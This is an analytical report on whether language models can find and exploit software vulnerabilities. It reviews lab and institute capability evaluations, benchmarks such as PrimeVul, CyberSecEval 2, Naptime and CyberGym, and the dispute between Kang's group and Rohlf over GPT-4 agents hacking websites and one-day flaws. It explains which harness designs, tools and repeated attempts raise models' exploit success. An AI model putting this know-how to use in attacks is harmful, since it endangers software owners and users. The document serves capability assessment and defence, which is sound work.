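The US institute's figures are far higher than OpenAI's for similar models. GPT-4o solved 27.5% of Cybench in the institute's tests, but OpenAI had reported 1% on professional contest tasks, also with ten attempts. The institute allowed more steps and used a different harness, and OpenAI had probably chosen harder tasks. At least in the o1 cards, OpenAI left out college and professional tasks that took only a single step or a textbook solution. Tasks labeled "professional level" evidently vary widely in difficulty,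 so it is of little use to compare a percentage from one card with another organization's.

The UK institute came closer to measuring discovery. It used 47 tasks, 32 of them private to make them less likely to be in the models' training data, and had experts rate each task's difficulty for particular skills, including finding vulnerabilities. On the discovery tasks, o1 solved 79% of those at the level of a technical person without security training and 36% of those at the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience. (The institutes' summary gives the overall apprentice score as 46%, but the results section gives it as 36%.) Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90% and 46% overall, which the institute considered within the margin of error of o1, so o1 did not repeat its lead on Cybench.

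The institutes drew only limited conclusions from these measurements of capability. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools. The UK institute tried only one agent design, had only two expert-level tasks, and wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Both institutes spent much less on the model than they would have paid a human for the same work. They didn't claim that o1 could not find unknown vulnerabilities, and the tasks would not have supported that claim.

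### o3, five weeks before the kernel find

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 dropped the Low and Medium levels from its scale and kept only High and Critical. A model now reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks in cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Discovery now counts toward High, the lower of the two levels, but only together with exploitation.

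A day later, OpenAI (2025) published the card for o3 and o4-mini and judged both below High. o3 solved 59% of the professional contest tasks, up from 13% for o1 four months earlier. OpenAI credited the gain to better use of tools and longer runs. It wrote that neither model had succeeded "sufficiently" on these tasks but did not say what score would have been sufficient.

OpenAI also introduced two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which the model had to get from one machine to protected data elsewhere. The harder one imitated a small online retailer. The models tried each range with only the goal, with a rough plan as a hint, and with partial code for the solution. None of them solved either range without the code. OpenAI considered this its main evidence against a High rating. The result is decent evidence about whether the models could run an attack from start to finish, but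 it shows little about whether they could find new flaws, because the steps in the retailer network relied on known attack patterns and documented vulnerabilities.

The security firm Pattern Labs tested both models for the same card. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. On challenges in vulnerability discovery and exploitation, o3 averaged 29% and the smaller o4-mini averaged 34%. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

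Thirty-six days after the card came out, a researcher published the Linux kernel flaw that he had found with o3. This didn't contradict OpenAI's rating, because one discovery directed by an expert is not automated discovery, and the High threshold required exploitation as well. It also didn't contradict Pattern Labs' conclusion, which was about moderately skilled attackers. But nothing in the card would have led a reader to expect the find. None of the tests that OpenAI described had o3 read the source code of a large, real program to look for an unknown flaw. The card therefore didn't help answer whether language models could find such flaws, which was the question skeptics and enthusiasts were arguing over.

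### From High to Critical

OpenAI's published scores rose quickly after that. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 10 December, gave capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5's score was less than half of o3's rate on professional tasks in April. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse, so OpenAI had presumably changed the tasks or the scoring, and the two sets of figures should not be compared directly. The rise from August to November probably reflects progress. According to *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025), OpenAI said that models could now work longer on their own, which made brute-force attacks possible. OpenAI also said it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

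Pattern Labs (now Irregular), an outside firm, included vulnerability discovery in its tests of GPT-5 for OpenAI. XBOW (2025), which builds an autonomous agent for security testing, claimed that GPT-5, when run inside its agent, was far more effective at finding vulnerabilities in live systems than OpenAI's tests suggested. XBOW sells the agent, so it has an interest in the comparison. It did not dispute OpenAI's assessment, but argued that the help that makes a model dangerous can come from software as well as from a person. OpenAI acknowledged the same gap in elicitation when it called its results a lower bound.

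OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The rating was a precaution and does not mean that OpenAI had shown the model to be over the threshold. In a post on the Critical threshold, OpenAI wrote that it had also assessed later models, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical, less than 17 months after rating o3 below High.

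The definition of Critical had become easier to meet by then. In 2023 it required zero-day exploits across all software projects, which perhaps no model or person could manage. Since 2025 it has required them only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under either framework, a model can also qualify by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish, without finding any zero-days. If OpenAI based Astra's rating on the zero-day part of the definition, the rating contradicts the first three readings of the skeptics' claim for that model. If it relied on the other part, the rating shows a dangerous capability but, like the Low ratings of 2024, doesn't settle whether the model finds unknown bugs.

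## Benchmark tests of vulnerability detection

University researchers tested models on reading source code and judging whether it contained a flaw, which OpenAI's contest tasks did not cover. Their results from 2023 and 2024 were the skeptics' strongest numerical evidence. In most of these tests, the model received some code and gave one written answer, without being able to run anything. In June 2024 two members of Google's Project Zero reran a test on which GPT-4 Turbo had scored close to zero, gave the model tools and repeated attempts, and got a perfect score. A low score could therefore result from the model's limits or from the way it was tested.

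### One piece of code, one answer

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested eight chat models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Google's PaLM2, on 228 pieces of code. The researchers wrote 48 of these themselves, three pairs for each of eight common kinds of flaw, with one program in each pair containing the flaw and the other the repair. Another 30 were the code before and after the repair of 15 real vulnerabilities in four open-source projects. The remaining 150 were altered copies of the handwritten programs. The questions named a kind of flaw to look for, such as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

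Guessing would get about 24 of the 48 handwritten programs right. When the researchers asked only whether the code had a given flaw, the five best models got between 22 and 29 right, and GPT-4 got 27. GPT-4 then got 43 right, or 89.5%, with prompts that included worked examples of the same kind of flaw, most of them with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tried 17 prompts and picked the best, which slightly inflates the score. Still, 16 more correct answers from changing the prompt is a large gain, and it was reported in one of the main skeptical papers.

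Changes that would not mislead a careful reviewer, such as new function names or a harmless call to a library function, also produced wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for PaLM2. The models tended to flag any use of `strcat`, a C function known for memory errors, even where the code used it safely, and to miss unsafe uses of `strncat`, a generally safer alternative. This resembles Anley's complaint that ChatGPT only produced the kind of text that usually follows such code.

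On the 15 real vulnerabilities, every model gave several wrong answers and often called the repaired code vulnerable. The worked examples had helped with the handwritten programs but did not help here. All 15 vulnerabilities had become public in 2023, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. The researchers did make the task easier by cutting files of up to 12,300 lines to fewer than 800, keeping only the functions connected to the flawed one. Their conclusion that language models were not yet ready for vulnerability detection was true of the models they tested, as they used them. It is a claim about the present that falls under reading 4 (not reliably or cheaply enough to matter).

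Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, asked why other studies had reported much better results. Those studies mostly trained smaller models on functions collected from security fixes, and the collectors had labeled every function that a fix changed as vulnerable. Programmers often change other things at the same time, so many labels were wrong. In BigVul, a popular collection, only 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable really were. Some collections also had exact copies of training functions in their test data. In one collection, these copies made up 18.9% of the test functions.

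Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They checked labels by hand and found about 90% were accurate. They trained models on older code, tested them on newer code, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of alarms that are right. StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, scored 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul. Bad training labels explain part of that fall, since the same model reached 18.05% after training on PrimeVul. The best of the five models trained on PrimeVul scored 21.43%, and extra training techniques added little.

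Accuracy is a misleading measure on the PrimeVul test because only 695 of its 25,911 functions were vulnerable. The five models classified 96.7% to 97.0% of the functions correctly, but a program that called every function harmless would have been correct for about 97.3%.

The hardest part of the test used 564 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and a repaired version that shared at least 80% of its text. StarCoder2 labeled both versions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and called both harmless in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, even when prompted to reason step by step. The researchers concluded that "fundamentally new approaches may be needed".

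This test is hard for any tool, though. The three static analyzers that Tang and colleagues tested on code before and after repair also did about as well as chance. A single function may not contain enough information to show whether it is safe, because that can depend on what the rest of the program passes to it. The result is good evidence that a model could not reliably judge an isolated function in early 2024, but weaker evidence that it was worse than existing tools.

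*Gemini* (2023) reports similar tests of Google's first Gemini models, which had to find vulnerabilities in the source code of single functions and identify security-related patches. In separate capture-the-flag tasks, the larger models solved various entry-level challenges, but all of the models struggled when a task needed longer exploration and planning. *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025) reports a "significant increase" in how much Google's newer model could help with cyber operations, though Google still placed the model below its threshold for a critical capability.

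### Ten flaws in 10,000 functions

Ding and colleagues also objected to the usual measures because vulnerable functions are rare, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable. A detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones, which would be much better than any result in PrimeVul. It flags 9 vulnerable functions and 999 safe ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the maintainer's 1,008 reports is real. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 168 hours, or more than four working weeks.

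If r is the share of vulnerable functions a detector catches, f the share of safe functions it wrongly flags, and b the share of all functions that are vulnerable, then the share of its reports that are real is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). On a benchmark of 1,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, a detector with r = 90% and f = 10% makes 450 correct reports and 50 false ones, so 90% of its reports are real. In a larger program where one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half its reports to be real.

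Ding and colleagues therefore proposed capping the false-alarm rate at 0.5% and measuring the share of flaws the detector still misses. The five models they trained on PrimeVul missed 89% to 92% of the flaws. In the invented program, such a model would find about one of the ten flaws and raise about 50 false alarms.

Newer models have the same trouble with this kind of question. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on single functions and found false-positive rates of 10% to 50%. A model with a 50% rate would raise 4,995 false alarms in the invented program. They recommend specialized models, the best of which had a false-positive rate of 9.7%, and 90.4% of its alarms were correct. If both figures come from the same functions, at least about half of those functions must have been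 vulnerable. In the invented program, that model would still raise about 969 false alarms.

The numbers change if the harness has to confirm each suspected flaw before anyone reads about it. For every function the detector flags, the model must write an input that crashes the program. The harness runs the program on that input and passes on the report only if the program crashes. If the model succeeds for six of the nine real flaws, the maintainer gets six reports, each with an input that reproduces the problem. Testing the 999 false alarms still takes computer time, but the maintainer never sees them. The other three real flaws go unreported. Repeated attempts also become worthwhile, because the harness discards the failures.

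This works best for memory errors, which tend to crash a program, especially under a memory checker. A missing permission check may not cause a crash. Not every crash is a vulnerability, and a test program may call a function in a way that the real program never does. So a few false reports would probably get through, but far fewer than 999.

### Meta's test and its conclusion

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a test suite that Meta published on 18 April, used this kind of automatic check. Its generators produced small random programs, about 100 lines long, each with a flaw and a known solution. Because the programs were new, no model could have seen them in training. The model had to supply an input that exploited the flaw, and the program's behavior determined the score, from 0 for failure to 1 for complete success. Some tests used buffer overflows, in which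 a program writes past the end of the space it has set aside. Others used a wider mix of memory errors, flaws in database queries, or puzzles in which the input had to satisfy many conditions at once.

Most models scored zero on all the database tests and on the buffer overflows, though GPT-4 scored 20% on the database tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "have a ways to go" before doing well on the benchmark and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defense "in their present states". They also found that models with better general programming skills did better, and suggested that the ability to exploit flaws might improve as those skills did.

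### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand thought Meta had made the task unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string of text in a fixed format. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. A human researcher would probably also fail under those rules. The Project Zero team had been building Naptime, a harness for variant analysis, since mid-2023, and ran it on Meta's benchmark in June 2024.

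They had five principles. A model should have room to reason at length, which in their experience consistently made its answers more accurate. It should be able to interact with the program, so it can learn from failed attempts. It should have specialized tools like those human researchers use, but simple enough not to overwhelm it. The harness should check every proposed solution automatically and with certainty. The harness should also start many independent attempts, because the models were very inefficient at pursuing several ideas within one attempt.

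The agent begins an attempt with the code browser, which shows it the source of any function and every place where the program uses that function. Once it suspects a flaw, it can write a short Python script to do calculations or build a precise input, which helps because language models often get exact arithmetic wrong. A debugger then runs the target on that input, pauses where the agent chooses and shows the values at that point. Google had compiled the target with AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it touches memory it should not, so errors that might otherwise go unnoticed cause crashes. If nothing crashes, the agent can revise its guess and try again, for up to 16 steps. It uses the last tool, the reporter, to claim success or give up. A claim counts only after a separate controller has checked that the program crashed or met whatever other condition the task sets.

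The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand scored each task by its best attempt, as OpenAI did with its contest tasks.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 | 0.16 | no result |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt with AddressSanitizer, 1 attempt | no result | 0.32 | 0.26 |
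| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with AddressSanitizer for memory corruption) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The best published score for buffer overflows rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Tools and room to reason accounted for most of the gain, since a single attempt in Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt scored only 0.20, all of it from half-solved tasks.

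The gain on memory corruption, from 0.24 to 0.76, is harder to interpret. The 0.24 was the best score by any model in Meta's tests, and GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.16. Adding AddressSanitizer, a memory checker, doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score without any agent, because it made more errors count as crashes. Glazunov and Brand also found an unintended shortcut in some of the generated programs. A routine that read characters stopped the program if it met one outside a small permitted set, so a model could cause a crash without finding the planted flaw. After they removed the shortcut, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. That is still well above the 0.32 from 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and AddressSanitizer, and in this case the advantage came mainly from combining tools with repeated attempts.

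The tools helped some of the other models much more than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on buffer overflows rose from 0.01 to 0.99. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 from 20 attempts with the tools and 0.19 without them, probably because it could not reliably make several tool calls in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26, then 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

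The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and what it can do with better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Naptime showed a gap of almost the whole scale, with the same model on the same tasks, only two months after Meta's paper. The first half of Meta's conclusion, that language models had a ways to go before doing well on this benchmark, was therefore already false for buffer overflows in April 2024, although nobody had shown it. Naptime was not run on the database tests, so the claim still stands for those. The result did not test the second half, that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack and defense, which is a claim under reading 4.

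Glazunov and Brand agreed with that second half. They wrote that "substantial progress is still needed" before such tools would have a meaningful effect on researchers' daily work, and called the models' vulnerability research "admittedly rather basic". Meta's tasks, like OpenAI's contest tasks, always contained a bug and did not require searching a large system. Glazunov and Brand compared solving them to running a fuzzer on one chosen piece of code during a manual review. Their assessment is one of the more credible doubts of that year because they wanted the technology to work and had just raised the scores themselves. Their team later developed Naptime into Big Sleep, the agent that found the SQLite flaw.

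### From planted flaws to real programs

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested models on a program in real use, the web server Nginx. The organizers of AIxCC, a competition for automated bug-finding systems, had planted 14 flaws in a copy of it. For each flaw, a model received the vulnerable file or files, the code of the program that would feed its input to Nginx, and the type of memory error to trigger. The researchers first repaired the other 13 flaws so that they would not distract the model. After a failure, the model saw the result, criticized its own attempt and tried again, with up to 15 attempts in all.

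OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws, or 92.86%. The smaller o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each triggered 10, the full version of o1 triggered 9, and GPT-4o triggered only 5. A caption in the same paper lists o1-preview at nearly 65%. It also lists scores of 11.76% and 17.65%, which equal 2/17 and 3/17, so the caption probably dates from an earlier count out of 17 challenges.

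Running o1-preview on all 14 flaws cost $105.54, or about $8 for each one it triggered, and o3-mini cost less than a dollar per flaw. These prices do not include finding the right file, which the researchers had done for the models, so they are not the full cost of discovering a vulnerability in Nginx. Some failures were close. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the right part of the server but never wrote an input long enough to cause the overflow. A fuzzer starting from that input might have triggered it.

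The researchers argued that the flaws were too recent to have been in any model's training data. That is convincing for o1-preview, but less so for the models they added in 2025, because the competition's organizers had by then published the flaws and their solutions. Even so, the result strongly suggests that models could do more than recognize textbook mistakes in short programs. By late 2024, at least one could, with feedback, demonstrate nearly every planted flaw in files from a real web server if someone told it where to look.

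*CyberGym* (2025) instead uses real flaws, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In its main task, an agent receives a description of the flaw and the whole code base from before the repair, and must produce an input that demonstrates the flaw. The agent has to navigate a large program, which neither Meta's tests nor the Nginx test required. Because the agent is given a description of the flaw, the main task measures how well it reproduces known flaws. In a harder version the agent works without the description, and in an easier one it also sees the repair, as an attacker does with a one-day.

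Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), tests agents on 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. The agent must identify a vulnerability in the code base, write an input that triggers it and then repair it. This is much closer to what a bug hunter does than answering a yes-or-no question about one function. Many of the flaws were found on systems as old as Ubuntu 16.04, which made the benchmark harder to build because current agents cannot run on those systems without extra work. A person or a fuzzer had already found every flaw in the collection, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find flaws that people and fuzzers have missed.

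## The dispute over agents that exploit known flaws

In 2024 a group around Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published three papers in which GPT-4 agents broke into websites and other software. The security researcher Chris Rohlf answered two of them in blog posts whose titles directly contradicted the papers' titles. Nearly all the flaws in the papers were planted or already public, as in CyberGym, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a model can find unknown flaws. Kang's group and Rohlf disagreed less on that question than their titles suggest.

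### GPT-4 against 15 test websites

For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, published in February 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues built 15 websites on their own machines, each with a planted flaw. The easiest had a textbook SQL injection flaw, which means the site passed a visitor's text to its database as part of a command. The hardest required the agent to combine two weaknesses. The agent could use a browser, run commands, write Python and read six public documents on web hacking. Its instructions encouraged it to be creative and to change strategy after a failure, but did not name the flaw. It had five ten-minute attempts at each site.

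GPT-4 succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 sites, and in 42.7% of all attempts. GPT-3.5 succeeded on one site, and eight open models succeeded on none. Without the documents and the detailed instructions, the share of sites on which GPT-4 succeeded fell from 73% to 13%, so elicitation mattered here as much as it did in Naptime.

The researchers then tried the agent on about 50 real websites, choosing older ones that looked neglected and leaving out those unlikely to have flaws. The agent found one flaw, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker put a script into a page that other people load. The affected site held no personal information, and the researchers did not name it because they couldn't reach its owner.

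This one find matters more for the scoring than the 11 planted flaws. If nobody knew about the flaw, GPT-4 had found an unknown bug in working software nine months before Google announced the SQLite flaw, and reading 1 (no unknown bugs at all) was already false. But no maintainer confirmed GPT-4's find and no outsider could check it, so it is not a documented counterexample. It also has almost no bearing on readings 2 and 3, because cross-site scripting is one of the most common flaws on the web and ordinary scanners look for it.

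Finding a flaw would also have cost more on the real sites. Fang and colleagues estimated $4.19 per attempt and $9.81 per successful attack on the test sites, compared with roughly $80 for a human analyst. A single attempt on each of 50 real sites would have cost about $210 and found one flaw. The difference is probably mostly because every test site had a flaw, while most real sites may have had none.

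### Rohlf's reply of February 2024

Rohlf (2024) replied on 19 February in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. He objected mainly that Fang and colleagues had not compared their agent with existing tools, so nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker anything new. Programs such as sqlmap, which finds and exploits SQL injection, and Burp, a toolkit for testing websites, already found the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. Rohlf himself had automated one of the paper's more complex attacks more than 15 years earlier.

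The objection was sound, and amounts to reading 2 (only what existing tools also find). But Rohlf had no baseline either. He concluded that existing tools did as well or better at much lower cost, though he hadn't run any of them on the same sites. He couldn't have, because Fang and colleagues had not published the sites.

In its later papers, Kang's group compared its agents with ZAP, a free scanner for websites, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. Both scored zero. This is weaker evidence against existing tools than it looks, because some of the flaws were in Python packages, which the group could not test with either tool. The group also did not run sqlmap or Burp, the two tools Rohlf had named, as separate baselines. It later gave sqlmap to one of its agents, which made the comparison harder still, because sqlmap might then have contributed more to a success than GPT-4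 did.

Rohlf also objected to the secrecy. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts, the six documents and the details of the test sites, though they offered them to researchers on request. Rohlf could not tell how complicated the sites were, or whether GPT-4 could read their source code, as one of the paper's examples implies. He thought publishing would not endanger anyone, because the attacks were not new. The group kept its policy, and in April it said OpenAI had asked it not to publish the prompts. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the experiments. This is a reason to trust the exact percentages less, but it doesn't suggest they are wrong.

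Finally, he considered one flaw found across 50 live websites a poor result. That rate is hard to judge, because nobody knows how many of the sites had a flaw to find. He also overstated the paper's finding when he said the flaw was not exploitable. Fang and colleagues had written only that it caused no concrete harm, because the site stored no personal information.

### Exploiting one-days, with and without the description

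In April the group moved to real software. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 published flaws that they could reproduce on their own machines. Fourteen had CVE numbers and one came from a 2017 academic study. Most were in web applications. Eleven had become public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized them. The agent was written in 91 lines of code and could use a browser, a terminal, a file editor, a code interpreter and web search.

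When given the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts and succeeded in 40% of all attempts. GPT-3.5 and the eight open models again exploited none. One of GPT-4's two failures was on a site whose menus the agent could not operate. The other flaw's detailed description was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with English instructions.

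Without the description, the success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15. GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases (33.3%) but could exploit only one of them. Fang and colleagues also wrote that it found 55.6% of the flaws published after its training data ended, but 55.6% is five out of nine, and they counted 11 such flaws.

The group traced the drop to planning. The agent usually settled on one type of flaw and tried variations of it without going back to consider others, much as GPT-4o stuck to failed plans in OpenAI's contest tasks. It was not giving up early, since it took almost as many actions without the description as with it, 21.3 against 24.3 on average. Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was far better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. Skeptics were making a similar point about discovery, although people usually cite this paper against them.

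GPT-4 pointed to the right flaw in 33.3% of these programs without being told what was wrong, though web search may have helped. Fang and colleagues did not report how many wrong flaws it also suggested, so the figure can't be used to calculate the false positive rate that reading 4 would require.

### Whether the agent looked up the answers

Rohlf (2024) replied on 21 April in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. Each was linked from the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's CVE catalog. Rohlf argued that because the agent could search the web, it had probably fetched and run these exploits. In his view, the result showed that GPT-4 was good at combining existing pieces, which he called a legitimate use, but not that it could work out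 an attack by itself.

Fang and colleagues listed web search among the agent's tools and described no measure to stop it from finding exploits. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* reported that GPT-4 needed the full CVE description and further information through embedded links, much the same route Rohlf described.

Whether it used them is harder to establish, because the group did not publish the agent's logs. Rohlf tried giving GPT-4 only the official description of one flaw, apparently the one in runc, a program for running software in isolated containers. GPT-4 failed, and Rohlf explained that the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. Fang and colleagues' agent succeeded on runc, and it needed only 10.6 actions on average, the fewest for any of the 15 flaws. The flaw became public in January 2024, too late for the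 model to have memorized the detail. It could have discovered it by trial and error, but copying seems likelier. (Rohlf's own test was a single informal one, and Naptime later showed how little a bare prompt reveals.)

But unless Rohlf's search missed some public exploits, copying them cannot explain all of the agent's successes. The agent exploited 13 flaws and only 11 had public exploits, so it had to construct at least two attacks from the flaws' descriptions or other material. In September, when Gregory (2024) asked how a human professional would compare, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology said the 87% might be an overstatement.

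The copying matters less for judging whether such an agent could help criminals than for judging whether it can reason about flaws. Attackers can use search engines too, and many companies patch late. In a study of how much models speed up the writing of exploits for patched flaws, Anthropic noted that the WannaCry attack of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. An agent that finds a public exploit, adapts it and runs it without help could help a criminal with little skill, so it was fair to let the agent search the web when testing for that danger. But Fang and colleagues had also suggested that GPT-4 showed an "emergent capability", while adding that this needed more investigation. Rohlf's objection weakens that suggestion, because an agent that may have copied its answers is poor evidence of a new ability to reason about flaws.

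### A zero-day to the model

The group's next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (June 2024), addressed the planning problem. A planning agent explores the website and decides what looks worth attacking. It passes its plan to a manager agent, which calls on specialists, such as one for SQL injection and one for cross-site scripting, and can call the same specialist again with better instructions. GPT-4 had struggled to abandon one idea and start on another, and under this design no single agent has to.

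People usually quote a success rate of 53% within five attempts, which comes from the first version. In the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) report 42% on 14 flaws, and 18% for single attempts. A lone GPT-4 agent without the description succeeded half as often over five attempts. MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating agents, scored zero, as did ZAP and Metasploit.

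| Test of GPT-4 agents | Flaws | Solved within five attempts | Solved per attempt | Model cost per success | Group's estimate for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in test websites | 15 | 73% | 43% | $9.81 | about $80 |
| One-days, with the public description | 15 | 87% | 40% | $8.80 | $25 |
| One-days, without the description | 15 | 7% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
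| Teams of agents, without a description | 14 | 42% | 18% | $24.40 | $75 |

The human costs are guesses based on an hourly wage and an assumed time per task, so they give only the rough size of the gap. They also leave out the comparison with free tools that Rohlf wanted.

All 14 flaws already had CVE numbers, with publication dates from 1 February to 24 May 2024, so none was a zero-day to the software's maintainers. Zhu and colleagues define a zero-day as a flaw unknown to whoever runs the system, but they applied the term based on what the model knew, choosing flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended and withholding the descriptions. Schneier explained the word this way in the June post quoted earlier.

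Many others took it literally. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still describes the flaws as unpublished and previously unknown. The confusion began with the April paper, although its title said "one-day". TechSpot's headline called those flaws zero-days, and so did the OECD's *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents.

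Even so, the result is relevant to discovery. If GPT-4 found about six published flaws without knowing of them, it could presumably have found the same six before anyone published them. Zhu and colleagues checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up through search engines or otherwise. This check removes Rohlf's main objection to the April paper, although they did not present it as a reply to him.

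The set-up made this easier than real bug hunting. Every program contained at least one flaw that the researchers had already exploited by hand, and there was a clear test of success. The researchers also adapted the prompts to each flaw, for instance by supplying a user account. The agents tended to fail when nothing on the site led to the vulnerable page, as in two cases where they had no obvious way to discover its address.

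One of the recorded runs may contain a real zero-day. On flusity, a website content management system, the cross-site scripting specialist exploited a different flaw of the same type as the published one. The published flaw was found in a later run. Zhu and colleagues did not say whether anyone had reported the extra flaw. It could have been unknown, or a feature that deliberately lets administrators post scripts.

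The peer-reviewed version also tested o3, the model used to find a Linux kernel vulnerability in 2025, and found that it did no better than GPT-4 in the same set-up.

### What Rohlf claimed and what each side predicted

Rohlf ended his April post by saying there was "still little evidence" that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. This claim concerned the evidence at the time, which puts it closest to readings 1 and 3, and it was fair. The public evidence for discovery then consisted mainly of GPT-4's 7% success rate without descriptions, one unconfirmed flaw on an unnamed website and companies' accounts of their own products. Naptime's results two months later gave some evidence of exploitation, though only of planted flaws in short programs. The SQLite announcement in November, less than seven months after his post, reported a novel flaw in heavily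 used software.

His titles are harder to defend than his arguments. "LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" was false unless "autonomously" excludes looking things up, since the agent exploited 13 of them without human help. In the post itself, he makes the weaker claim that the paper had not proved GPT-4 could exploit such vulnerabilities without existing exploits.

In February Rohlf saw no significant new offensive capability "just yet", but he did not predict that models would stay weak. His one forecast was that the models then in training would give defenders a significant advantage in detecting attacks and improving code, and he set no deadline for it. The SQLite find supports the forecast, because Google found the flaw in order to report it.

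His comparison of attackers and defenders was weaker. He wrote in April that language models helped defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers, but he gave no measurement, the same fault he had found in Fang and colleagues. He also called it a false narrative that the AI models of the time were dangerous for cybersecurity and must be controlled. That was a reasonable view of GPT-4, and OpenAI held a similar one, but it does not apply to the models of 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that these models find vulnerabilities in real code and write working exploits for them on several independent benchmarks.

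Kang was more willing to make predictions. He said in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* that cyber threats "will only increase", which is too vague to test. According to TechSpot, he expected agents built on later models to let people with little skill exploit flaws. The University of Illinois' *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* reports that he also suggested releasing models in two tiers, a limited version for the public and another for authorized developers. By 2026 he and his co-authors were more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether agents would help attackers or defenders more.

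In April 2024, Fang and colleagues wrote that better planning and additional agents would probably raise GPT-4's success rate when it had no description of the flaw. They tested this in a June paper, in which a team of agents exploited about twice as many flaws as a single agent.

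## Language models joined to fuzzers and static analysers, 2023 to 2025

Kang's group gave GPT-4 a browser and a terminal and tested it mostly on known flaws. Other researchers connected models to fuzzers and static analysers and ran the combination on software in real use. By November 2024, when Google announced its SQLite find, these combinations had already found dozens of unknown bugs. Whether those finds refuted the claim that language models find no unknown bugs depends on how much the model contributed to each one.

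### Warnings that a static analyzer left undecided

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, built LLift on top of UBITect, a static analyser that searches the Linux kernel for code that reads a variable before it has been given a value. UBITect's first stage scans the kernel quickly and flags about 140,000 places, most of them harmless. Its second stage traces the possible paths through the code to remove false alarms, but it discards about 40% of the warnings unresolved because checking them takes more than ten minutes or too much memory.

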